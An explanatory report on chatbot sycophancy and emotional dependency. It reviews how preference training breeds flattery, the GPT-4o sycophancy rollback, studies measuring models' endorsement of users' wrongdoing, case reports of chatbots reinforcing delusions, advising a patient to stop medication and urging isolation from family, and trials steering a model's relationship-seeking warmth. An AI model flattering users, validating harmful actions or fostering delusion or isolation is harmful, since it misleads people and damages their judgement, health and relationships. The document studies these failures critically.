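Wrong answers that take the user's side are harder to train away because they can please her, whereas a visitor given a wrong answer about a museum is disappointed and may complain. Preference training can turn raters' slight preference for agreement into a strong habit in the model through the following steps.

1. Take two replies to the woman who quarrelled with her sister. Reply A takes her side, and reply B asks what her sister would say.
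2. Raters lean slightly towards A. Dohnány's team attributes such leanings to confirmation bias, which is a preference for information that fits existing beliefs, and to the tendency to reason towards comforting conclusions. Suppose raters choose A 55% of the time.
3. The scoring model converts this preference into a lead of about 0.2 points for A.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these scores. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of the training is

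$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

5. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4. If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the new one gives A 88% of the time.

These numbers are only an illustration. Real training stops short of the ideal result, and raters also reward accuracy, which can favour B. But the calculation shows that a chatbot can learn to flatter even when its raters are neither vain nor careless.

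Dohnány and colleagues call this proxy failure, because the developer uses raters' approval as a stand-in for users' long-term interests. Good intentions may not prevent it. They cite a study in which training meant to make chatbots more empathetic also made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories and validate users' incorrect beliefs.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it praised almost anything they typed. The company withdrew the update within days. It later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test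 that specifically tracked sycophancy and released the update anyway.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The flattery predates that update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, and they tested an earlier version of GPT-4o, from November 2024.

Most previous tests had looked for agreement with false statements, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng's team measured social sycophancy, their term for affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the user's statement but still affirms the user's actions.

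They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models whose weights are public. There were three sets of messages:

- 3,027 requests for advice, each paired with a reply from a newspaper-style columnist or from users of the discussion site Reddit
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where the forum's verdict was that they were
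- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document

Human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the requests for advice, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models did so 48% more. They appear to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

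The first and third rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action, because human annotators could not reliably sort the rest. For a typical model, this left replies to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. Cheng's team reports that models still endorsed actions far more than people did when it counted the other replies in various ways.

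The forum result is hard to interpret. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they told the models to output only a verdict, for or against the poster, so a model that guessed at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. To separate flattery from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the same models condemned posters whom the forum had cleared. The forum's verdict is also only one online community's opinion, although Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online workers as judges.

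The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and the journal published the results in March 2026. GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model among the 11. Companies have released other models since, and developers can train against sycophancy, so the percentages are not current rates for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They do show that several companies' models shared the problem and that it did not come from one faulty update.

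### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect their readers. The 2025 version of the paper reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The journal version adds a third, for a total of 2,405 participants, all in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI system had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as either reasonable and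 morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated difference, in points, between participants whose chatbot or adviser agreed with them and those whose chatbot or adviser disapproved.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
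|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or from AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair the conflict meant agreeing that one should apologise, do something to improve matters, or change one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chats, perhaps because people already had firm views about their own quarrels. But half an hour or less with an agreeable chatbot still made a measurable difference in these chats, which most resemble the case of the woman and her sister.

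Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the adviser was human changed the effect on people's judgement of the conflict, although participants trusted a supposed human more. In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. People often described the agreeable chatbots as "fair" or "honest", so they may have mistaken their own opinion, repeated back to them, for an outside one. The agreeable replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain why readers were less inclined to apologise.

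The comparison group received critical replies rather than neutral ones, because the researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as approval. An unknown part of each difference may therefore come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the agreeable chatbot judged them more accurately than the critical one did. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's verdict can influence people, but not that those who heard agreement ended up with the less accurate view. The imagined disputes are better evidence on that point, if one accepts the forum's verdicts.

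The experiments also measured intentions rather than actions, and someone who says she is unwilling to apologise may still do so the next day. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. But the recipient was imaginary, and this analysis was exploratory.

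The paper's title refers to "dependence", which is more than the data can support. Participants rated how likely they were to use the chatbot again for similar questions. A high rating does not show that they found it hard to stop, since people would also give one to a good plumber. The ratings do show that flattery attracts users, which gives companies a reason to leave it in place.

A letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, credits the research with establishing a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and human behaviour. This overstates the finding, because the researchers used written instructions to produce the agreement and did not vary the model's training. The evidence that training causes sycophancy comes from other sources, including what happened with GPT-4o.

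### False beliefs that grow in conversation

Someone who quarrels with a sister will sooner or later hear her side, but some beliefs meet less resistance. Dohnány and colleagues, several of whom work for Microsoft or Google DeepMind, describe how exchanges between a user and a chatbot could strengthen a delusion. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

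Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues have started meeting without him and may be plotting to get him dismissed. The chatbot tends to agree with users and match the tone of the conversation, so it replies that his suspicion is understandable and helps him look for signs. He takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable, impartial source, and his next message is more certain. The model now has a longer, more suspicious text to continue, and its next reply goes further. The same process could strengthen a belief that the chatbot understands him as nobody else does, and he might then talk less to the people who would tell him he was wrong.

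A friend might also agree at first, but most friends eventually get worried or bored. A user who dislikes a chatbot's scepticism can start a new conversation or tell it to behave differently. Dohnány's team expects the risk to be higher for people with psychosis, who may form confident beliefs on little evidence, and for people who are isolated.

To test part of this account, they had copies of the model GPT-4o-mini play both roles in 300 conversations about a worrying event at work. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were, and each chatbot had one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Over ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is evidence that a chatbot can adapt to a suspicious user in an unhelpful way, but it doesn't show how a person would respond, since no people took part.

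The evidence about people consists mainly of case reports. Two of the psychiatrists on Dohnány's team have seen similar dynamics in their own patients with emerging psychosis or mania. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the student Ramos, collects many more cases from newspapers, lawsuits and tests in which researchers posed as patients. In one case, ChatGPT persuaded a woman with severe mental illness that her diagnosis was wrong and that she should stop taking her medication. In another, a man with no history of mental illness came to believe he was living in a simulated world and followed a chatbot's instruction to have "minimal interactions" with friends and family.

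Where someone has saved the conversation, a case report can show exactly what the chatbot wrote and whether the delusion came first. These records establish that chatbots sometimes endorse delusions and encourage dangerous decisions. Showing that the person would have stayed well without the chatbot is much harder. Mania can make people talk and write for hours, so heavy use may be an early symptom of the illness. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when Dohnány and colleagues wrote, and some of them would have become psychotic in any given year whatever software they used. Frances and Ramos acknowledge that their collection is "necessarily anecdotal", but still conclude that chatbots should not have been released without extensive safety testing.

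A chatbot's own account of what it did is very weak evidence. When the man who believed in the simulation confronted his chatbot, it said it had manipulated him and 12 other people. Frances and Ramos report this as a remarkable admission. But Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to back down too readily when users challenge them. A model that agrees with a delusion may also agree with an accusation.

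To estimate how often this happens, researchers need large samples of ordinary conversations, such as the Claude conversations that Anthropic has searched for distorted beliefs. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, they would also have to follow users over time and compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots.

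## When reliance becomes unhealthy dependency

A woman who asks a chatbot about her sister every evening relies on it, but that alone does not show that anything is wrong. People also rely on dictionaries, pharmacists and relatives. Several common words make it hard to distinguish ordinary reliance from harmful reliance.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Using a system in place of one's own effort or another source | A cook asks a voice assistant to convert ounces to grams |
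| Trust | Believing that a system will do what one expects of it | A patient believes a chatbot's summary of a leaflet, whether or not she acts on it |
| Overreliance | Accepting an answer that is wrong or that called for checking | A lawyer files a document citing court cases that a chatbot invented |
| Habit | Repeating an action on cue, with little thought | A commuter opens a chatbot whenever he sits down on the train |
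| Attachment | A bond that makes contact comforting and separation upsetting | A user grieves when an update changes her companion chatbot's personality |
| Dependency | Needing something in order to function or feel well | A programmer cannot get any work done while the service is down |
| Addiction | Losing control of one's use and continuing despite serious harm, sometimes without enjoying it any more | A student keeps deleting and reinstalling an app while failing his courses |

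People can rely on something without trusting it, as passengers do with a bus that is often late when there is no other. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 2,784 people worked with labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. So overreliance comes partly from trust and partly from avoiding effort.

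Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Reliance to Overreliance* that someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer has clearly relied on it too much, but that no similar test shows how much emotional support is too much. They therefore look at the character of the reliance rather than the amount, and consider it a problem when it is compulsive, crowds out other people, or leads the user to hand over important judgements.

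### Two conditions

Unhealthy dependency is reliance that does the user more harm than good and that the user has difficulty cutting back. This definition is more useful than the circular ones researchers sometimes give for AI dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition as excessive use of AI that leads to dependence and addictive trends, which leaves both "excessive" and "dependence" unexplained.

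A student who lets a chatbot do her reading, sees her marks fall and goes back to the books has corrected a mistake. Relying on the chatbot did her more harm than good, but she could stop. By contrast, someone who needs glasses would find it very hard to manage without them but loses almost nothing by wearing them. Milton's team used glasses as an example in their questionnaire so that respondents would not assume all dependence is bad.

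Hours of use are only a rough guide to unhealthy dependency, and the definition does not include them. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average in research by OpenAI and MIT that included a month-long study of 981 people. But unhappy people may also use chatbots more.

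Reliance can be "hard to reduce" because nothing else does what the product does, as with the glasses, or because a person decides to cut down but doesn't manage to. The definition covers both because either can keep someone in reliance that is bad for her. A person in the first situation needs a substitute, while a person in the second needs help with self-control or a product that is easier to stop using.

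### Four hard cases

A blind man points his phone at letters, tins and medicine boxes, and an assistant describes them aloud. He would find the assistant very hard to give up, but it lets him read his post without asking a neighbour. His dependency is not unhealthy, because he gains far more than he loses. He can still rely too much on a particular answer. If the assistant misreads a dose, he may have no easy way to notice, so he should check doses with a pharmacist. He should also have a backup in case the company raises its price or closes the service, but he doesn't need to use the assistant less because of that risk.

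Some drivers cannot find their way across town without a map app. For most of them, this means a bad afternoon when the phone dies, but it could be dangerous for a volunteer who drives an ambulance through valleys with no signal. Whether a driver's dependency is unhealthy therefore depends on her circumstances as well as on what she can no longer do. It also depends on how hard it would be to relearn the routes, which she may never have tried to do.

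When a lonely man talks only to a chatbot, it may well do him good if he would otherwise speak to nobody, but it may be doing him harm if he would otherwise have gone back to the lunch club he left when his wife died. Milton and colleagues likewise heard from one young adult who used AI for support when no people were available and another who turned to it in preference to people they knew. The effect can also change over time. A chatbot that helps the man through the first month of bereavement might be the reason he stays at home by the end of the year.

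The most difficult case is a user who is content but has stopped seeing her friends. She reports no harm and has never tried to cut back, so there is no clear evidence of either condition. People also drop their friends for a novel, a religious order or a new husband, and others usually accept that this is their decision. But her contentment does not prove that her reliance is healthy, because some harms come late, such as having nobody to visit her when she is ill. And if the chatbot has been telling her that her friends never understood her, it may have helped create the preference that now seems to justify using it. Bengio and colleagues hold that autonomy includes having values that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception.

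She would learn more from two weeks without the chatbot than from an argument about her values. If she manages easily and then goes back to it, she probably just prefers using it. If she gives up on the second night, she has learned that stopping is harder than she thought. Until she tries, there is not enough evidence to call her dependent, though her friends can still tell her that they miss her.

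### Who judges the cost, and against what

Users know best how much comfort a tool gives them, but they can be slow to notice what they lose by relying on it. One student in the study by Milton and colleagues said that using AI for schoolwork had improved their grades but reduced how much they learned. The grades come at the end of term, while the missing knowledge may not matter until a later course or a job.

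Friends and relatives may notice problems that a user overlooks or hides, but they can also be reacting to the novelty of the tool. One respondent knew a parent who had asked a chatbot for a daily routine for the children, including wake-up times and bedtimes, and saw this as a sign that the parent was struggling. The respondent might not have been concerned if the routine had come from a book.

It seems best to let the user decide what matters to her and to let other people supply facts she may have missed. The company that makes the chatbot has useful records of her behavior, but it also benefits when she keeps using the chatbot.

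Reliance on a chatbot should be compared with what the person would realistically do without it. A student might have written the essay himself or copied a friend's. Someone on a six-month waiting list for therapy would have spent those months without a therapist. A government, however, could spend money to shorten the list, so it should not conclude that a chatbot is good enough just because it is better than nothing for someone who is waiting.

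### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure dependency with a scale, which is a set of statements that people rate, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers add up or average the ratings to get a score. Many of the statements come from older scales, with the chatbot substituted for something or somebody else.

One set of questionnaire statements about dependency comes from the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists developed to measure emotional dependence on a partner. Others are based on internet addiction research, with questions about lost sleep, hidden use and failed attempts to cut down. Some researchers have adapted measures of adult attachment. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scale, which covers whether people seek the AI out, turn to it for safety,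 draw confidence from it and feel distress when separated from it. Nguyen and colleagues note that another scale, LLM-D12, separates dependency on AI for tasks from dependency on it for a relationship.

Milton's team asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly to rate items from several of these scales. The team recruited participants in the summer of 2025 through a paid survey site and a newsletter for interns. Seventy-four agreed somewhat or strongly that they were dependent on chatbots. The table compares their median answers with those of the other 216. The lowest possible rating is 1.

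| Statement | Scale | Self-described dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | Problematic ChatGPT use | 3 out of 4 | 1 |
| "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available" | Affective dependence | 2.5 out of 5 | 1 |
| "When an AI chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" | Affective dependence | 1 out of 5 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | AI dependence and addiction | 2 out of 4 | 1 |
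| "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" | AI dependence and addiction | 1 out of 4 | 1 |
| "The use of AI chatbots has damaged my relationships" | AI dependence and addiction | 1 out of 4 | 1 |
| "I suffer from sleep deprivation due to excessive use of AI chatbots" | Problematic ChatGPT use | 1 out of 4 | 1 |

People who called themselves dependent mostly rejected the statements meant to identify dependence. At least half of them gave the lowest possible rating to the statements about control, relationships and sleep. They scored highest on the statement about absorption, which people also report when reading a good book.

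Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss what dependence on a chatbot is like. In their own words, respondents described turning to it constantly, using it to save effort, and handing over learning, decisions and the handling of emotions. One could not start a project without first brainstorming with AI, and another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. Several thought their abilities were fading, and one felt almost helpless without a chatbot despite knowing full well that they could learn without it. The scales cover little of this because they were borrowed from work on relationships and gambling, where people don't worry about handing over their thinking.

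But young adults may also use "dependent" as loosely as people who say they are addicted to coffee. Milton's team had no separate measure of harm, such as exam results or clinicians' reports, so they could not tell whether the scales are too strict or the respondents used the word too loosely. Both are probably true to some extent. Judging by the respondents' answers about control and damage, most of the 74 did not have an unhealthy dependency of the kind found in addiction. Some may have had a slower kind, which keeps people from ever developing a skill or confidence.

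The 74 used chatbots more often than the others, typically several times a day rather than several times a week. Session length made no significant difference. A person who checks every small decision with a chatbot may never use it for long at a time.

### The charge of turning ordinary use into illness

The psychologists Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in a 2025 article, and Milton and colleagues share the concern that borrowing clinical terms can make ordinary behaviour look like a disorder. Replacing "AI chatbots" with "electricity" in the statements above shows how this happens. Almost everyone always needs electricity to be available and feels upset without it, so a high score on such items may show only that something is useful.

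The borrowed wording also leads to odd questions. A partner can grow distant, but it is unclear what a respondent should picture when asked about a chatbot that "distances itself". A scale that mixes fondness with distress can produce misleading results. If researchers count anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable as part of dependency, and then find that dependent users are more anxious, that result follows partly from their definition.

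Chen's team tried to avoid this by measuring the bond separately from any harm. Their 20-item scale, tested on 673 Chinese users, covers how real the relationship feels, anxiety about separation, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. A high score means a strong bond, and researchers can then ask whether people with strong bonds do better or worse than others. The separation items still overlap with distress, so the scale only partly avoids the problem.

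Some items remain valid despite the critics' argument. Gambling shows that people can become addicted without taking a drug, and people do not say they have tried and failed to cut down on electricity. Items about failed attempts to cut down and about damage to sleep, work or relationships match the two conditions of unhealthy dependency. Researchers would do better to build scales around these items, with new ones on lost skills and confidence, than to count enthusiasm and closeness as symptoms.

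### What users say about themselves

Some people struggle to stop using chatbots. For *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026) collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other called r/ChatbotAddiction. Users described relapses, distress after quitting and attempts to rebuild their days around exercise and other people. One had exchanged almost 13,000 messages with the same chatbot.

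Zhu and colleagues used language models to help sort posts by main theme. Of the 1,185 posts in their breakdown, fewer than half of those they had collected, they placed 38.57% under difficulties with self-regulation. That share depends heavily on the choice of forums, since people who are happy with their chatbot have little reason to post on r/ChatbotAddiction. The researchers say their study cannot show how common such problems are in clinical terms, or whether chatbots caused the distress or were a way of coping with it. They also found that users often resisted being treated as irrational, even while describing their distress.

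Chen and colleagues interviewed 52 Chinese adults, chosen because they had emotional relationships with AI. Of these, 35 described the AI as a romantic partner, and 33 spoke of negative reactions to it being unavailable or losing its memory. Some compared the loss of their shared history to profound grief. One interview question asked people to imagine that their whole chat history had disappeared, so some of these reactions may have been to a loss that had not happened. Grief is also evidence of attachment more than of unhealthy dependency, since people grieve for dogs that did them no harm.

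Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 chat histories donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding histories that were only role-play. They found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the histories and visible harm in 10.5%, or about 12. This does not mean that most of these users were dependent. Only 9.8% of users' messages showed behaviour related to overreliance, and the researchers treat it as a sign of risk, not proof of harm.

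Many of the histories were also too short to reveal a compulsion. Among the 63 donors with usable dates in their files, some of them role-players, the median history spanned a tenth of a day. The figure for harm could be too low, because a user who has stopped answering her friends' calls may never mention it to the chatbot.

### How common it appears to be

No survey has yet counted the people who meet both conditions in a representative sample. In the study by Milton and colleagues, 74 respondents (26%) described themselves as dependent, but all of the respondents were young and used chatbots every week. Only five of the 74 reported using chatbots for companionship, so the 26% mostly reflects dependence on chatbots for help with work, study and decisions.

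The most widely quoted estimate comes from OpenAI's own records. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's guidelines distinguish healthy engagement from patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

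A small share of ChatGPT's users is still a large number of people. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its estimate in October 2025, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), so the estimated 0.15% would have been 1.2 million people. Weekly users had passed 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), and the same share would now be 1.8 million. But the share may have changed, since both the users and the models are different from those of a year ago.

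OpenAI also warns that its detection system wrongly flags some conversations, which matters a great deal when the behaviour is rare. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that 1,000 in every million users are attached and the system catches 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds about 700 people. The system then flags about 1,500 users in a million, or 0.15%, but nearly half of them are not attached, and it misses 200 attached users. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time about whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, but it gives no such figure for recognising attached users.

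Bengio and colleagues cite the 0.15% to support the claim that some users have developed, or risk developing, "pathological emotional dependence". This goes further than OpenAI, which describes only potentially heightened attachment. The company's example of emotional reliance is a user who tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. Many people might type that after a bad evening and go out with friends the next day.

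## Emotional dependency on chatbots

A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they rely on it to an unhealthy degree for comfort or company and feel distress when they cannot reach it. Questionnaires and chat histories suggest that a few users are dependent in this way, but cannot show whether the chatbot caused it. To find out, researchers have to randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow them for weeks, as two large trials have done.

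### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something, the pleasure it gives, and wanting it, the urge to seek it out. The two usually occur together, but not always. A long-term smoker may barely enjoy a cigarette and still go out in the rain to buy a packet.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens with chatbots. The woman who asks about her sister might be delighted by the chatbot's sympathy in the first week. By the fourth week, she might be able to predict what it will write but still feel uneasy on a night without it.

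Chatbot use is worrying when people enjoy it less, miss it more, and are no better off for it. Fading pleasure alone is not a bad sign. The excitement of a marriage also wears off, but a healthy attachment deepens at the same time because the couple get other things from each other. In rare, severe cases, as with drugs or gambling, people keep using the chatbot even though it is ruining their health or livelihood. More often, it takes up time they would otherwise have spent on sleep, exercise or friends.

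### Turning warmth up and down inside a model

Kirk's team, based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose weights Meta has published. They wanted to vary the model's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning its attempts to bond with the user by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, revealing more about itself over time, and showing personal interest in them.

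A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it calculates the next word. The researchers used three language models, one of them Llama-3.1-70B itself, to generate about 16,000 examples, each pairing a reply that sought a relationship with one that avoided it. From these pairs they trained a steering vector, *v*, which is a single list of numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more probable when added to the activations and less probable when subtracted. During each chat, the software changed the activations *A* at the 31st layer:

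$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \lambda v$$

With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is warmest and most personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers could have put "be friendly" or "be formal" in the model's standing instructions, but users can override those during a chat. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner partway through a chat, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as more relationship-seeking at each higher setting and found it about equally coherent throughout.

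Raising the chatbot's warmth setting also made it more sycophantic. Its score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trials. The trials therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

The warm settings were plausible. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median model from 2025 corresponded to a setting of 0.28. Another language model did the scoring, and the trend may not have continued since.

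### Four weeks of conversation

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census by age, sex and ethnicity, signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five settings, to conversations about either emotional and personal matters or UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without notes on their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions roughly a month later. Both trials ran between April and June 2025.

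Few people dropped out. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation in the main trial, 1,820 reached the last session. The researchers paid £12 an hour, which probably helped keep people in the trial.

The table compares people whose chatbot had a positive setting with those whose chatbot had a negative one. Differences are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference |
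|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Wanting its help between sessions and acting on what it said | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
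| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

People found warm, relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth. About half of this change came from people getting bored with the warm chatbots, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month. The rest came from people getting used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

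Sadness at parting, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster at the warmer ones. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The approaching loss may have revealed an attachment. But people may also have been sad to finish a pleasant daily routine, and the trial had no group doing some other daily activity for comparison.

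Over the month, people's sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with warmer chatbots.

Moderately warm chatbots were the most appealing, and they also produced the most attachment and the strongest intention to seek AI companionship later. All three were lower at the warmest setting, presumably because some people found so much friendliness from a machine off-putting. A company that tests several versions and keeps the one users like best could therefore choose a version close to the one they become most attached to, without measuring attachment. Tests that last one session would also overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month.

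Because ratings take little effort to give, the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took time and earned no extra money. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had talked to it once. Those who said goodbye had reported more sadness at parting than those who did not, 66 points compared with 36.

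The test gave less clear results for warmth. Many people also said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding settings did not differ significantly overall. Kirk's team suspects that some were curious how such a formal program would respond to a farewell. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% at the other settings.

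People assigned to discuss emotional topics relied on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy, by 8.6 points, and the gap widened over the month. Surprisingly, giving the chatbot notes on earlier conversations made it seem only slightly more like a friend and did not make it more enjoyable.

### One extra case in 23 people

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose liking and wanting of the chatbot moved in opposite directions. For each participant, they estimated one trend in how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot and another in sadness at parting. Both trends rose for 44.8% of participants and fell for 19.1%. Another 12.7% liked the chatbot more over time but felt less sad at parting. The remaining 23.4% liked it less but felt sadder at parting, which the researchers call the dependency profile.

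To compare settings they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to come to harm, and it depends only on the share affected with exposure, *p*₁, and without it, *p*₀:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_1 - p_0}$$

One version of the paper compares relationship-seeking chatbots with relationship-avoiding ones and reports an odds ratio of 1.28 and a number needed to harm of 23, meaning one extra person with the dependency profile for every 23 users. These figures imply that about 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding chatbot had the profile, compared with about 25% of those with a relationship-seeking one, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. Another version reports an odds ratio of 1.32 and one extra person in 20, which implies 21% and 26%. It also reports one extra person in 12 when emotional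 conversations with a warm chatbot are compared with policy debates with a cold one.

The comparisons of warm and cold chatbots included about 800 people in each group, and the one-in-12 comparison included about 400 in each. A rough 95% interval around the 4.4-point difference runs from less than one point to more than eight, so the true figure could be anywhere from one extra person in several hundred to one in 12.

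The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only whether the warm chatbots had more people with the profile, not fewer. This is defensible when theory predicts a direction, but it halves the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect. In the second set of figures, the p-value for warm against cold chatbots is 0.012. Doubling it gives 0.024, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for emotional topics against policy rises from 0.037 to 0.074, which is above the threshold. The evidence is therefore moderate for an effect of warmth and weak for an effect of topic.

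The label is a bigger problem than the test, because it applied to any participant who liked the chatbot less over time and missed it more, however slight the changes. Someone who found the chatbot a little dull by the twentieth conversation and felt a little sad on the last Friday would qualify. About 68% of participants missed the chatbot more over time, and about 43% liked it less. If the two trends were independent, 29% of participants would show both by chance. The actual share was 23%, so liking and wanting moved in the same direction more often than chance would predict.

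The profile also omits both conditions of unhealthy dependency. People could fit it without being worse off, and none had tried to cut down, because the researchers set the timetable. The 23.4% therefore does not estimate how many people would become dependent. Kirk's team also compared the gap between each person's two trends, and found clearly larger gaps among those given warm chatbots or emotional topics. This supports the proposed mechanism better than the count of people does, because the count depends on whether nearly flat trends fall just above or just below zero.

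### Well-being and beliefs about consciousness

A month of using relationship-seeking chatbots had no measurable benefit for people's emotional or social health. Before and after the trial, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, relationship-seeking ones changed the emotional health score by −0.02 standard deviations and the social health score by +0.05. The margins of error rule out an average gain or loss of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect.

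People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, by about three points out of 100. This effect shrank over the month. In a separate experiment, members of the same team found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that the advice does not improve their well-being.

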